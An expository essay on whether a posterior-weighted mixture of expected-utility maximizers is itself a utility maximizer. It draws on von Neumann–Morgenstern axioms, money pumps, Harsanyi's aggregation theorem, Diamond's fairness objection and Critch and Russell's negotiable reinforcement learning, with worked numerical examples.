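# Is a posterior-weighted mixture of expected-utility maximizers itself a utility maximizer?

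## What is mixed, and what counts as maximizing expected utility

An expected-utility maximizer is an agent that assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. Decision theorists treat it as the standard model of a consistent agent. A system can combine several such agents, each with a different utility function, and give each one influence in proportion to its probability given the evidence. Whether that system is also an expected-utility maximizer depends on how it combines the agents and on what counts as a utility function.

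The question comes up for language models because developers first train a network to predict the next word in text by an enormous number of authors, who had different goals and beliefs. Inferring what sort of author wrote a passage helps predict how it continues, so one can model the network as a weighted set of simulated agents, with weights that change as more text comes in. How closely real systems fit this model is an empirical question, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the answer. It applies equally to a committee, or to a robot whose designers are unsure which of several goals to give it. In all these cases, a component is one of the expected-utility maximizers that make up the mixture.

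### Utility and the four axioms

Utility in this literature is a summary of preferences, and one reads it off from choices between lotteries. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses three holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the lottery is exactly as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, and Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has utility 3/4. In general, a lottery L that yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, O₂ with probability p₂ and so on has the expected utility

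EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + …

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam is assigned 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok moves to 4, and the person's choices stay the same. Utility is unique only up to scale and zero point, like temperature in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This complicates mixtures, because two people's preferences alone give no exchange rate between their utilities. They can share the whole ranking, including the 3/4, even if one would love Cardiff and the other considers it the least bad option.

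John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms exactly when the agent maximizes the expected value of some utility function.

*Completeness* requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. A tenant choosing between a flat near work and a flat with a garden satisfies this by preferring one, or by being content to let a coin decide. A small discount distinguishes indifference from an inability to compare. If the tenant is indifferent, taking five pounds off the rent of either flat will make them prefer that one; if they still can't say which they prefer, completeness fails. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the axiom holds automatically for economists who equate preference with choice, since the agent always ends up choosing something. That reading fits badly with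 a system that acts at random, which may choose differently from the same menu on different days.

*Transitivity* requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in those comparisons prefers less sugar. The drinker can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one, and no three numbers can be ordered that way.

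Under *independence*, a preference between two lotteries stays the same when both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. Someone who prefers the train to the bus should still prefer it on hearing that there is an even chance the trip will be cancelled, because the cancelled trip is the same either way. People violate this axiom, and the best-known case comes from the economist Maurice Allais. In a version with 100 numbered tickets, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. Replacing the $2,400 on those 66 tickets with nothing in both options leaves a choice between $2,500 on 33 tickets and $2,400 on 34, and many of the same people switch to the $2,500. If u($0) = 0, the first preference requires 0.34·u($2,400) > 0.33·u($2,500), and the second requires the reverse.

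*Continuity* requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a street to pick up a $10 note accept a small chance of death for $10, even though many of them feel that no such chance is worth it. The axiom fails only for an agent that treats some outcome as infinitely better or worse than the others.

### Bayes' rule for the weights

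A posterior weight is the probability of a component after the evidence so far. Take, as an illustration, a network trained on the columns of two financial writers, one cautious and one bold. The cautious writer produced 30 per cent of the columns, so before any text arrives the weights are 0.3 and 0.7. Then comes a sentence advising readers to keep six months' wages in the bank. At that point in a column the cautious writer would produce such a sentence with probability 0.6, the bold one with probability 0.1. Bayes' rule multiplies each old weight by the probability that the component gave to what actually appeared, and divides by the total so that the new weights add up to 1:

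- cautious: 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and 0.18 / 0.25 = 0.72
- bold: 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, and 0.07 / 0.25 = 0.28

Ratios make further updates easy. The odds went from 3:7 to 18:7 because the sentence was six times as likely to come from the cautious writer as from the bold one. A later sentence three times as likely to come from the bold writer would move the odds to 18:21, giving the cautious writer a probability of about 0.46. A sentence that both would write equally often leaves the odds unchanged.

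### Two ways to act on the weights

Suppose the system with weights 0.72 and 0.28 has to choose where to put a sum of money. The entries in the table are expected utilities, so they already account for risk.

| | Savings account | Index fund | Single share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious component | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Bold component | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |
| Weighted sum | 0.72 | 0.772 | 0.28 |

A policy mixture acts as one of its components would, with that component chosen at random according to the weights. Here it opens the savings account with probability 0.72 and buys the single share with probability 0.28. It never buys the index fund, because neither component would. A utility mixture is a single optimizer that maximizes the weighted sum of the components' expected utilities. Here it always buys the index fund, so the two mixtures never choose the same action, even though they have the same components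 and weights.

Predicting text gives a policy mixture. If the author is cautious with probability 0.72, the best forecast of the next sentence is 0.72 times the cautious writer's probabilities plus 0.28 times the bold writer's, and a program that samples from that forecast behaves like one of the two writers picked at random. A utility mixture also requires the two components' utilities to be on a common scale. Multiplying all the bold component's utilities by ten doesn't change its preferences or the policy mixture, but it changes the weighted sums to 0.72, 2.536 and 2.8, so the utility mixture now buys the single share.

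The first thing to settle about a mixture is therefore whether it averages the components' actions or their utilities. If it averages utilities, it also matters whether the components agree about the probabilities. If it averages actions, making it a policy mixture, the system can pick one component and keep it for a whole history, meaning the record of actions and observations in one unbroken interaction, or it can pick again at every decision. Finally, the weights can stay fixed, or they can change with outside evidence, the setting, or the system's own actions.

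### Money pumps and Dutch books

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it certainly worse off. In Gustafsson's opening example, an academic in 1955 prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), prefers B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), and prefers C to A. The academic starts with A, and the dean charges $20 each time to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. After the three swaps, the academic has the original contract and $60 less.

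An academic who foresaw all this would take C and turn down the next swap. Gustafsson grants that foresight blocks the simple pump, but he has a version that survives it. The dean first offers to close the matter at once, with the academic keeping A and paying a small fee. If the academic refuses, the dean offers B, and if the academic refuses that too, C. The academic reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take C over A. The middle offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and they would take B. That makes the opening offer a choice between A less the fee and B. If the fee is small enough, the academic still prefers A, and so pays to keep a contract they could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

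For arguments of this kind, Gustafsson requires that the agent know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to someone better informed is no sign of irrationality, and that its preferences stay constant throughout. A mixture that picks a new component between offers doesn't meet the second condition, so its losses may need a different explanation.

There are also money-pump arguments for independence. In *On expected utility*, Carlsmith (2022) imagines an agent who prefers puppies to mud but, before a coin toss, pays to change "puppies on tails, flowers on heads" into "mud on tails, flowers on heads". If the coin lands tails, the agent pays again to get the puppies back. Either way, the first payment is lost. This agent is dynamically inconsistent, because the plan it judges best in advance is not the one it judges best when it has to carry it out.

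A Dutch book is the betting counterpart of a money pump. It is a set of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together lose money whatever happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Dutch Book Arguments* gives a short example. An agent has a degree of belief of 0.51 in a statement and 0.51 in its negation. It will pay 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the statement is true, and 51 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it is false. The two tickets cost $1.02 and together pay exactly $1, so the agent loses 2 cents whether or not the statement is true.

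Any set of betting odds that violates the axioms of probability allows a book of this sort. Lehman and Kemeny independently showed the converse in 1955: with restrictions on which bets are allowed, odds that obey the axioms are safe from a sure loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dutch Book Arguments* stresses that the loss is certain only if someone offers the bets and the agent takes them. An agent whose odds violate the axioms may never meet a bookmaker, or may decline to bet, but the possibility of a Dutch book still reveals a flaw in the odds.

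### Why some utility function always fits

If outcomes can be whole histories, every mixture maximizes some utility function, so it is not enough to ask whether one exists. Shah (2018) showed this in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (the title first had "imply" in place of "entail"), as part of a debate about whether advanced AI systems must pursue goals. The construction starts with any policy that fixes one action after each history, and assigns an action utility 1 if the policy would take it at that point and 0 otherwise. The policy maximizes this utility because it gets 1 at every step and any departure from it gets less. This works for a robot that only twitches and for an agent that always chooses the action whose name begins with "A". *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?*, by AI Impacts, similarly argues that, for any single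 record of behavior, the agent could have a utility function that ranks that record above every other.

A policy mixture randomizes, so the construction needs a small change. The utility function now assigns 1 to every history that the system has some chance of producing, and 0 to all others. Whatever the system does then gets the maximum utility, so its policy is optimal, but so are many other policies. The function that makes a 72–28 split between the savings account and the single share optimal also makes it optimal to split 50–50 or to buy the share every time. Language models are a more extreme case because, unless the developer cuts off the unlikely words, the standard output calculation gives every word in the vocabulary some chance. Every history then gets utility 1, and every policy is optimal.

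Choosing a different utility function would not recover the 72/28 split. The expected utility of a random choice is an average of the options' expected utilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A maximizer can therefore randomize only among options that it ranks equal best.

Shah concluded that being representable as an expected-utility maximizer is no evidence about whether a system has goals. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, accepted Shah's argument as technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behavior. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagreed with Shah, arguing that coherence arguments do create pressure toward such behavior. That dispute is about what advanced AI will be like, and the question about mixtures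 can be answered without settling it.

Carlsmith's reply is more useful here because it separates two questions. The first is whether a physical system has preferences at all, and how anyone could tell what they are. He finds that hard and leaves it open. The second is whether every set of preferences fits some utility function. Plainly not, since someone who prefers puppies to flowers, flowers to mud, and mud to puppies has preferences that fit none. One can still excuse three losing fruit trades by treating apples on Monday and apples on Wednesday as different goods, but Carlsmith asks whether the person really cares which day the apple comes.

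Gustafsson turns a similar idea into a rule, on which two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. Under this rule, "contract A" and "contract A, when I could have had it for free" are one outcome. Not everyone will accept the rule, and applying it takes an argument about what rationality requires. But some limit of this kind has to be set before looking for a utility function, because without one a utility function can always be found.

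### Three standards for a verdict

Judging a mixture by one standard alone would hide most of what is interesting about it, so it helps to have three.

**One utility function over ordinary outcomes** has to account for the system's choices at every decision and in every setting. Ordinary outcomes are things like the money, the job or the holiday, regardless of how the system got there or when it chose. People usually mean this when they call something an expected-utility maximizer, and the four axioms apply to it directly.

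**A single utility function may also depend on a hidden variable**, a fact that an observer can't see, such as which component the system drew. For example, savings accounts could have high utility if the system drew a cautious component and low utility if it drew a bold one. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, which derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, excludes this with an axiom that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists as State Neutrality: learning which state of the world is actual must not change how the agent ranks outcomes. Dropping that axiom weakens the standard, but it still excludes some behavior as long as the hidden variable is something definite, like the result of a draw. If the variable could be the entire history, Shah's construction would be allowed again.

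**No sure loss** means that nobody can assemble a set of trades or bets, each acceptable to the system when offered, that costs the system money on every possible result of the draws. All the components must want more of the money, since otherwise it isn't clear that anyone has lost. The exploiter may know the components and the weights but can't see a draw that is hidden from the system itself.

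A system with one utility function over ordinary outcomes, increasing in money, also meets this last standard. Each trade it accepts leaves its expected utility at least as high as before, so no series of trades can leave it certainly worse off. The same argument works with a hidden variable that stays fixed throughout the trades. If the variable changes partway through, the trades are no longer evaluated with the same utility function, and the argument fails. Avoiding sure loss also doesn't imply having a utility function. A system that refuses every offer can't lose anything, but it also refuses free money, so no utility function that increases with money describes it.

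## Averaging the utilities of agents who share beliefs

When the components agree on how likely each outcome is, a utility mixture is itself an expected-utility maximizer, and the proof takes one line. Give component 1 the weight w₁ and component 2 the weight w₂. For any lottery L, the weighted sum of their expected utilities is

w₁·EU₁(L) + w₂·EU₂(L) = Σ p(o)·[w₁·u₁(o) + w₂·u₂(o)]

where the sum runs over the outcomes o, and p(o) is the probability that both components assign to o. The expression in square brackets is one number for each outcome, so it is a utility function over ordinary outcomes, and the mixture maximizes its expected value. It therefore satisfies all four axioms and, if both components want more money, is safe from a sure loss.

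The economist John Harsanyi proved a less obvious converse in 1955. If a group satisfies the axioms and respects the unanimous preferences of its members, it has to rank lotteries by a weighted sum of their utilities.

### Harsanyi's theorem

*A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* (Greaves) states the theorem's three premises for a fixed set of people and a finite set of outcomes. The first two are that each member's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory, and that the group's ranking does too. The third is the Pareto principle: if every member finds lottery A at least as good as lottery B, so does the group, and if some member also strictly prefers A, so does the group. The theorem assumes shared beliefs because everyone ranks the same lotteries with the same probabilities. These premises imply that one can choose a utility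 function for each member so that the group always prefers the lottery with the higher total expected utility.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) gives a proof with almost no mathematics. Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so a banana has utility 1 for each of them and a coconut has utility 0. For the group, giving each of them a banana has utility 1, and giving each a coconut has utility 0. Suppose an apple has utility 0.6 for Ann and a strawberry has utility 0.5 for Bob. The task is to find the group's utility for giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

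Compare two bets on a fair coin. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has an even chance of an apple in both bets, and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry in both. Since neither of them cares which bet they get, the group must be indifferent too. With Ann's fruit written first, this means that

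½·U(apple, strawberry) + ½·0 = ½·U(apple, coconut) + ½·U(coconut, strawberry)

so the group's utility for the apple and the strawberry together is the sum of its utilities for each one alongside a coconut.

Ann is also indifferent between an apple and a 60 per cent chance of a banana, with a coconut otherwise. If Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the group has to share her indifference, so U(apple, coconut) = 0.6·w, where w is the group's utility for giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. The same reasoning for Bob gives U(coconut, strawberry) = 0.5·v, where v is the group's utility for giving Bob the banana and Ann the coconut. These two utilities add up to 0.6·w + 0.5·v, which is a weighted sum of Ann's utility (0.6) and Bob's (0.5), with weights w and v.

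The proof requires Bob to believe that the coin is fair. If he thought heads more likely, he would prefer the first bet, and the proof would fail. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023), which applies the theorem to AI agents that serve several people, includes the same caveat. It also notes that the weights must be the same in every state of the world and under every policy.

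The proof also assumes that any fruit for Ann can be combined with any fruit for Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi relied on an assumption of this kind for decades before stating it in 1992. The components of a mixture often care about the same outcome, so their results can't vary independently. The theorem still holds, but the proof requires more linear algebra and the weights may not be unique. For example, if two components have identical utility functions, weights of 0.3 and 0.7 produce the same group preferences as 0.7 and 0.3.

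### When the weights are probabilities

The same formula also applies to a single robot whose designers are unsure which of two goals to give it. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) describe a weighted coin that lands on 1 with probability w₁ and on 2 with probability w₂ to determine which of two decision problems the agent is in. An agent that can't see the coin expects w₁·EU₁ + w₂·EU₂ from any policy. If the coin represents uncertainty about which utility function is right, the natural values for w₁ and w₂ are the posterior weights.

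Critch and Russell use the coin to describe every policy that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one component without being worse for another. With two components, each policy corresponds to a point whose coordinates are the components' expected utilities. Choosing between two policies at random gives a point on the straight line between them, so the set of attainable points is convex. Each Pareto-optimal point lies on the upper-right edge of this set, where some straight line touches the set without cutting into it. The slope of that line gives the weights for which the policy is optimal.

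Harsanyi also gave a version of this argument, called the impartial-observer theorem. He imagined a rational person who has an equal chance of ending up in anyone's place, with that person's tastes, and who ranks outcomes accordingly. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain that this observer also adds up the utilities. The utilities get equal weight because the chances are equal, so a posterior of 0.72 and 0.28 would weight them unequally.

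### A compromise that neither component would choose

Suppose two components have equal weights and the options are a week in the mountains (a), a week at the beach (b), and a week at a lake with hills around it (c).

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Component 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Weighted sum | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The utility mixture picks c, which neither component would pick alone. The policy mixture tosses a coin between a and b, which gives each component an expected utility of 0.5. Both components prefer c, which gives each of them 0.6, so the policy mixture is Pareto-dominated, meaning that some available alternative is better for at least one component and worse for none.

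At every weight strictly between 0 and 1, some other way of randomizing is worth as much as the policy mixture to one component and more to the other. For example, if component 1 has a weight of 0.72, the policy mixture is worth 0.72 to component 1 and 0.28 to component 2. Choosing a with probability 0.3 and c with probability 0.7 is also worth 0.72 to component 1, but it is worth 0.42 to component 2.

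A utility function that ranks a and b equal and puts c below them would make the coin toss optimal. It satisfies the axioms, so by Harsanyi's theorem it must go against a unanimous preference, and here both components prefer c to the coin toss. It is still a weighted sum, −5·u₁ − 5·u₂ + 6, which gives 1 for a, 1 for b and 0 for c. The negative weights mean that the group works against both of its members. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, noted that his original premises allow this, because they only required the group to be indifferent when all its members are. Excluding negative weights takes the stronger Pareto principle. Without it, the theorem can fail to restrict the group's preferences over a given menu at all. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that, in general, if the members' preferences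 are diverse enough, some linear combination of their utilities fits any expected-utility preference over the menu.

The policy mixture's procedure is known in social choice theory as random dictatorship, which draws one member by lot and does whatever that member wants. In 1977 Allan Gibbard studied voting rules that use only the voters' rankings of three or more options and may involve chance. He proved that random dictatorship is the only kind that never rewards a false ballot and never selects an option that every voter ranks below some other one. The coin toss between a and b meets the second condition because component 1 ranks a first and component 2 ranks b first. Its defect appears only before the toss, when both components prefer c to an even chance of a or b.

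Averaging utilities rewards misreporting. If component 1 falsely reported a utility of only 0.3 for c, the weighted sum for c would fall to 0.45, and c would lose to both a and b. This matters for a committee but much less for a single program, whose components don't usually report their own utilities.

The coin toss looks better if unanimity is about what the members would choose, not how well they expect to do. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) applies a Pareto principle to choices, in a setting where each person's choices may be random. A planner who respects this principle must choose according to a weighted average of the members' choice rules, as a policy mixture does, so a planner who averages expected utilities violates it. But a component that maximizes expected utility prefers c to the coin toss, so the usual Pareto principle fits this mixture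 better.

### The missing exchange rate

The choice of c depends on the components' scales, just as the choice of the index fund did. Multiply component 2's utilities by ten, and the weighted sums for a, b and c become 0.5, 5 and 3.3, so the utility mixture picks b. Dividing by ten instead gives 0.5, 0.05 and 0.33, so it picks a. The compromise c wins only if the multiplier is between 2/3 and 3/2. (Adding a constant to component 2's utilities changes nothing, because it raises all three sums equally.)

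Multiplying one agent's utility function by ten has the same effect as changing the weights from 1:1 to 1:10. The evidence can therefore fix the posterior weights exactly without determining what the mixture does. The mixture is still an expected-utility maximizer for every choice of scales, but different choices can produce different maximizers.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the scales either. It implies that suitable utility functions exist, but Greaves points out that a sum that represents the group's preferences correctly for one choice of functions will generally misrepresent them for another. Harsanyi thought that a rational group must act as if it could compare its members' utilities, just as a rational person must act as if they had probabilities for everything. Philosophers disagree about whether his theorem presupposes or implies such comparisons. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk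 think it does neither.

They do show how to fix the scales for people. If we can say that Ann in one outcome is exactly as well off as Bob in another, and it makes no difference who is at which level, then Ann and Bob must have the same utility function of well-being. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights from a related assumption, that each individual has a "polar" alternative outside the menu and that these alternatives are comparable. It is much harder to say when a simulated cautious columnist is as well off as a simulated bold one.

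People who are unsure which moral theory is true have the same problem. They may want to weight each theory by its probability, but two theories may not measure value in the same unit. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord discuss several remedies in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). A simple one is to rescale each utility function so that its best option gets 1 and its worst gets 0. For theories that can't be compared directly, they favor giving all the functions the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Both methods undo the multiplication by ten and restore c.

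Both rescalings depend on which options one includes. If we add an option d that is worth 0 to component 1 and −9 to component 2 on the original scale, component 2's utilities run from −9 to 1. Rescaling them to run from 0 to 1 gives a, b and c the values 0.9, 1 and 0.96. With equal weights, a then scores 0.95 and c only 0.78, so the mixture switches from c to a because of an option that neither component would ever choose. Equalizing the variances also makes it switch to a.

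If the mixture rescales utilities separately for each menu, its preferences can be cyclical. On a menu of two options, both methods make the gap between better and worse the same size for every component, so the mixture prefers the option favored by the components with more total weight. Suppose three components have equal weights, and one ranks a over b over c, another b over c over a, and the last c over a over b. Two of the three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the mixture has all three preferences. This is the same cycle as that of the academic with the three contracts, and the dean's trades would work on the mixture too.

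Fixing the scales once, over a single list of all conceivable options, gives the mixture one utility function again. But someone has to choose the list and, for the variance method, decide how much each item on it counts. The method that sets each component's best and worst options to 1 and 0 also fails if some component's utilities lack an upper or a lower limit. Both methods assume that no component cares more than another overall, which may be false if there is a fact about how much each one cares.

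### Diamond's objection and Harsanyi's reply

The economist Peter Diamond argued in 1967 that a group shouldn't have to satisfy independence. Segal, in *Randomization and fairness axioms and objections*, illustrates the objection with one kidney and two patients, each of whom assigns utility 1 to getting it and 0 to not getting it. Giving the kidney to either patient produces a total utility of 1. Tossing a coin gives each patient an expected utility of 0.5, which also adds up to 1, so a group that adds up utilities is indifferent between all three options. Many people think the coin toss is better because it gives both patients a fair chance.

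Anyone who strictly prefers the coin toss violates independence. Suppose the group is indifferent between the two allocations, a and b. Independence implies that it stays indifferent when each is mixed half and half with a. Mixing a with itself gives a, and mixing b with a gives the coin toss, so the coin toss can't be better than a. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* generalizes the result and finds that even very weak requirements of fair chances conflict with independence.

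This is the previous example without c. The policy mixture does what Diamond recommends, but the utility mixture might give the kidney to patient 1 every time.

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, side with Diamond. They cite an 1841 shipwreck, after which a judge held that the crew of an overloaded longboat should have drawn lots to decide which passengers to put overboard. They keep the Pareto principle but replace independence with weaker conditions, so that the group ranks options by a quadratic function of the members' expected utilities. One of their examples multiplies the two members' expected utilities, which gives 0 for a and b, 0.25 for the coin toss and 0.36 for c. A concern for fair chances can therefore make the coin toss better than a or b without making it better than c.

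In his 1975 reply to Diamond, Harsanyi denied that lotteries make an allocation fairer, as Epstein and Segal report. He added that even if they did, life is already a lottery, since accidents of birth and personal history determine who needs what. He asked why a bureaucratic lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature". Few people, for instance, would want to reassign everyone's genes at random to give everyone a fair chance of good ones.

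A related objection is that if tossing a coin is better than giving the kidney to patient 1, then tossing again should also be better once the coin has picked patient 1, and so on forever. Epstein and Segal answer that patient 2 has already had a fair chance by then, so there is no reason to toss again. But then the group has to change how it ranks outcomes as it goes along.

In their example, a group chooses the plan that maximizes the product of its members' expected utilities, then abandons it. Two people need one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and there are two units of money to share. One unit of money is worth 2 to either person, and two units are worth 3. The group's best plan is to toss a coin for the health and split the money equally, which gives each person an expected utility of 7 and a product of 49. A plan to give the loser all the money would score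 only 42.25. But suppose person 1 wins the health and the group then applies the same formula to the remaining choice. Splitting the money now gives 12 × 2 = 24, while giving it all to person 2 gives 10 × 3 = 30, so the group gives person 2 all the money.

Epstein and Segal avoid this dynamic inconsistency by changing the formula after the toss to account for the chance person 2 had. Under the new formula, u₁·u₂ + 12·u₁ + 2·u₂, splitting the money scores 172 and giving it all to person 2 scores 156. The group sticks to its plan, but its ranking of the same two allocations now depends on what might have happened, so no single utility function over ordinary outcomes describes its preferences.

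Bradley and Stefánsson describe another way a planner could prefer the coin toss. A half chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. If a kidney is worth 1 to each patient and a half chance of one is worth 0.55, the coin toss totals 1.1, and a planner who adds up the patients' values will prefer it. But patients who value chances this way don't maximize expected utility, so this solution doesn't work for a mixture of expected-utility maximizers.

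The force of Diamond's objection depends on what the components are. Patients and committee members can have a claim to a fair chance. But when a robot is unsure which of two utility functions is right, the weights express its uncertainty, and neither function is a person it could treat unfairly. The robot then has no fairness-based reason to prefer the coin toss, so Diamond's case against independence doesn't apply.

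## Agents with different beliefs

The one-line proof for agents who share beliefs depended on p(o), a single probability for each outcome. When the components disagree about probabilities, there are two natural ways to combine the components. One is to average their beliefs, average their utilities, and maximize expected utility using those averages. The other is to calculate each component's expected utilities from its own beliefs, and then average those. The two methods agree when the components share beliefs. Otherwise, the first can contradict a preference that all the components have, and the second gives the system a utility function that depends on something that may not exist.

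### Averaging beliefs and utilities separately

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel at dawn, although either can back down. Each assigns utility 1 to winning, 0 to calling the duel off, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. If each believes he has an 85 per cent chance of winning, the duel is worth 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.1 to him, so both prefer to fight.

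On average, their beliefs give each man an even chance of winning, and their utilities come to −2 whoever wins. A group that uses these averages expects −2 from the duel and 0 from calling it off, so it rejects the duel even though both men want it. With unequal weights, the group prefers the duel only if one man has more than 97.6 per cent of both the weight on beliefs and the weight on utilities.

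Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, proved that this is a general problem. They assume that the group's beliefs depend only on its members' beliefs and its values only on their values, that the group adopts any belief all its members share, and that its decisions are always Pareto-optimal. The group must then take its beliefs from a single member. Philippe Mongin also showed in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem fails when people's beliefs differ, as Pivato and Tchouante (2024) explain in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*.

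A utility mixture avoids the conflict because it never averages the beliefs. With equal weights, it gives the duel 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1 and lets the men fight. But no utility function over ordinary outcomes describes its preferences. It would assign the duel −2 if it were certain that the first man would win, and also if it were certain that the second man would. So it prefers calling off the duel to either ending, but prefers the duel to calling it off. An agent with one probability function and one utility function can't have these preferences, because its value for the duel is an average of its values for the two endings.

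The mixture's preferences over lotteries over plans still satisfy all four axioms, because its value for a lottery is the average of its values for the plans. But the mixture violates State Neutrality, Savage's condition that learning the state of the world must not change how an agent ranks outcomes. Suppose the state is which man is stronger, and the stronger man would win. In the state where the first man is stronger, his victory adds 0.5 × 0.85 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.15 × (−5) = 0.05 to the mixture's total. In the other state, the same victory would add 0.5 × 0.15 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.85 × (−5) = −2.05. The mixture therefore prefers his victory to no duel in the first state, but has the opposite preference in the second.

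### A coin that picks both the facts and the goal

*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) studies two parties who disagree about how the world works and build a machine to act for both of them. Critch and Russell give the same analysis. They represent each party's view as a complete decision problem, with the possible states of the world, the probabilities of moving between them, the probabilities of what the machine will observe in each, and a utility for every sequence of states. The two problems must have the same possible actions, the same possible observations and the same number of steps, but may differ in everything else.

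We can use the weighted coin from the previous section to combine the two problems. When the parties had the same beliefs, the coin picked only a utility function, but now it picks a whole decision problem. If it lands on 1, the world works as the first party believes and the first party's utility counts, and likewise for 2. The machine's expected utility is still w₁·EU₁ + w₂·EU₂, but each party's term now uses that party's own beliefs.

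Critch and Russell's lemma is that a policy is Pareto-optimal for the two parties if and only if it is optimal for this combined problem under some choice of weights. (Ties need extra care if one of the weights is 0.) The geometric proof in the previous section still works because it doesn't involve comparing the parties' beliefs about the world. It requires only that the machine can choose a policy at random before it starts and then stick to it, and that both parties agree on the odds of that random choice.

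The lemma turns a problem about two parties into a problem about one agent, and the standard theory of sequential decisions applies to one agent. At each point, an optimal agent picks the action with the highest expected utility given everything it has observed. Here the observations are also evidence about the coin, so Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the party gave to those observations. The machine therefore has to maximize

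w₁·P₁(observations)·EU₁(action) + w₂·P₂(observations)·EU₂(action)

where the expected utilities take the observations into account. The weights w₁ and w₂ never change, but the products in front of the expected utilities do. Dividing them by their total gives the posterior weights. If both parties gave the observations the same probability, that factor cancels and what remains is Harsanyi's weighted sum. The formula uses the probability of the observations given the machine's actions, so the machine's own choices don't count as evidence for either party.

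### Betting on the color of a cake

In Critch and Russell's example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them gets utility 0 from no cake, 20 from half and 30 from all of it, and neither cares what color the cake is. Alice assigns a probability of 90 per cent to the cake being red and 10 per cent to it being green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. The robot sees the color before it divides the cake.

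Suppose they start with equal weights. If the cake is red, the products are 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, so the posterior weights are 0.9 and 0.1. If it is green, they are 0.1 and 0.9. The weighted sums are then:

| | Red cake | Green cake |
|---|---|---|
| All to Alice | 27 | 3 |
| Half each | 20 | 20 |
| All to Bob | 3 | 27 |

The robot gives Alice the whole cake if it is red and gives Bob the whole cake if it is green. In effect, it settles a bet between them. Alice and Bob each expect 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy, compared with 20 from sharing the cake. This policy is optimal whenever Alice's starting weight is between 2/11 and 9/11.

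A robot that kept the same weights after seeing the cake couldn't do this. If Alice's weight is r, giving her the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), whatever the color. If r is below 1/3, the robot always gives Bob the cake, and Alice gets 0. Between 1/3 and 2/3, it always splits the cake, and each of them gets 20. Above 2/3, it always gives Alice the cake, and Bob gets 0. At exactly 1/3, splitting the cake ties with giving it all to Bob, so the robot could choose between them by color, but Alice would still get at most half the cake and expect at most 20. The case of 2/3 is the same with Alice and Bob exchanged. So under every fixed r, at least one of them expects less than 27.

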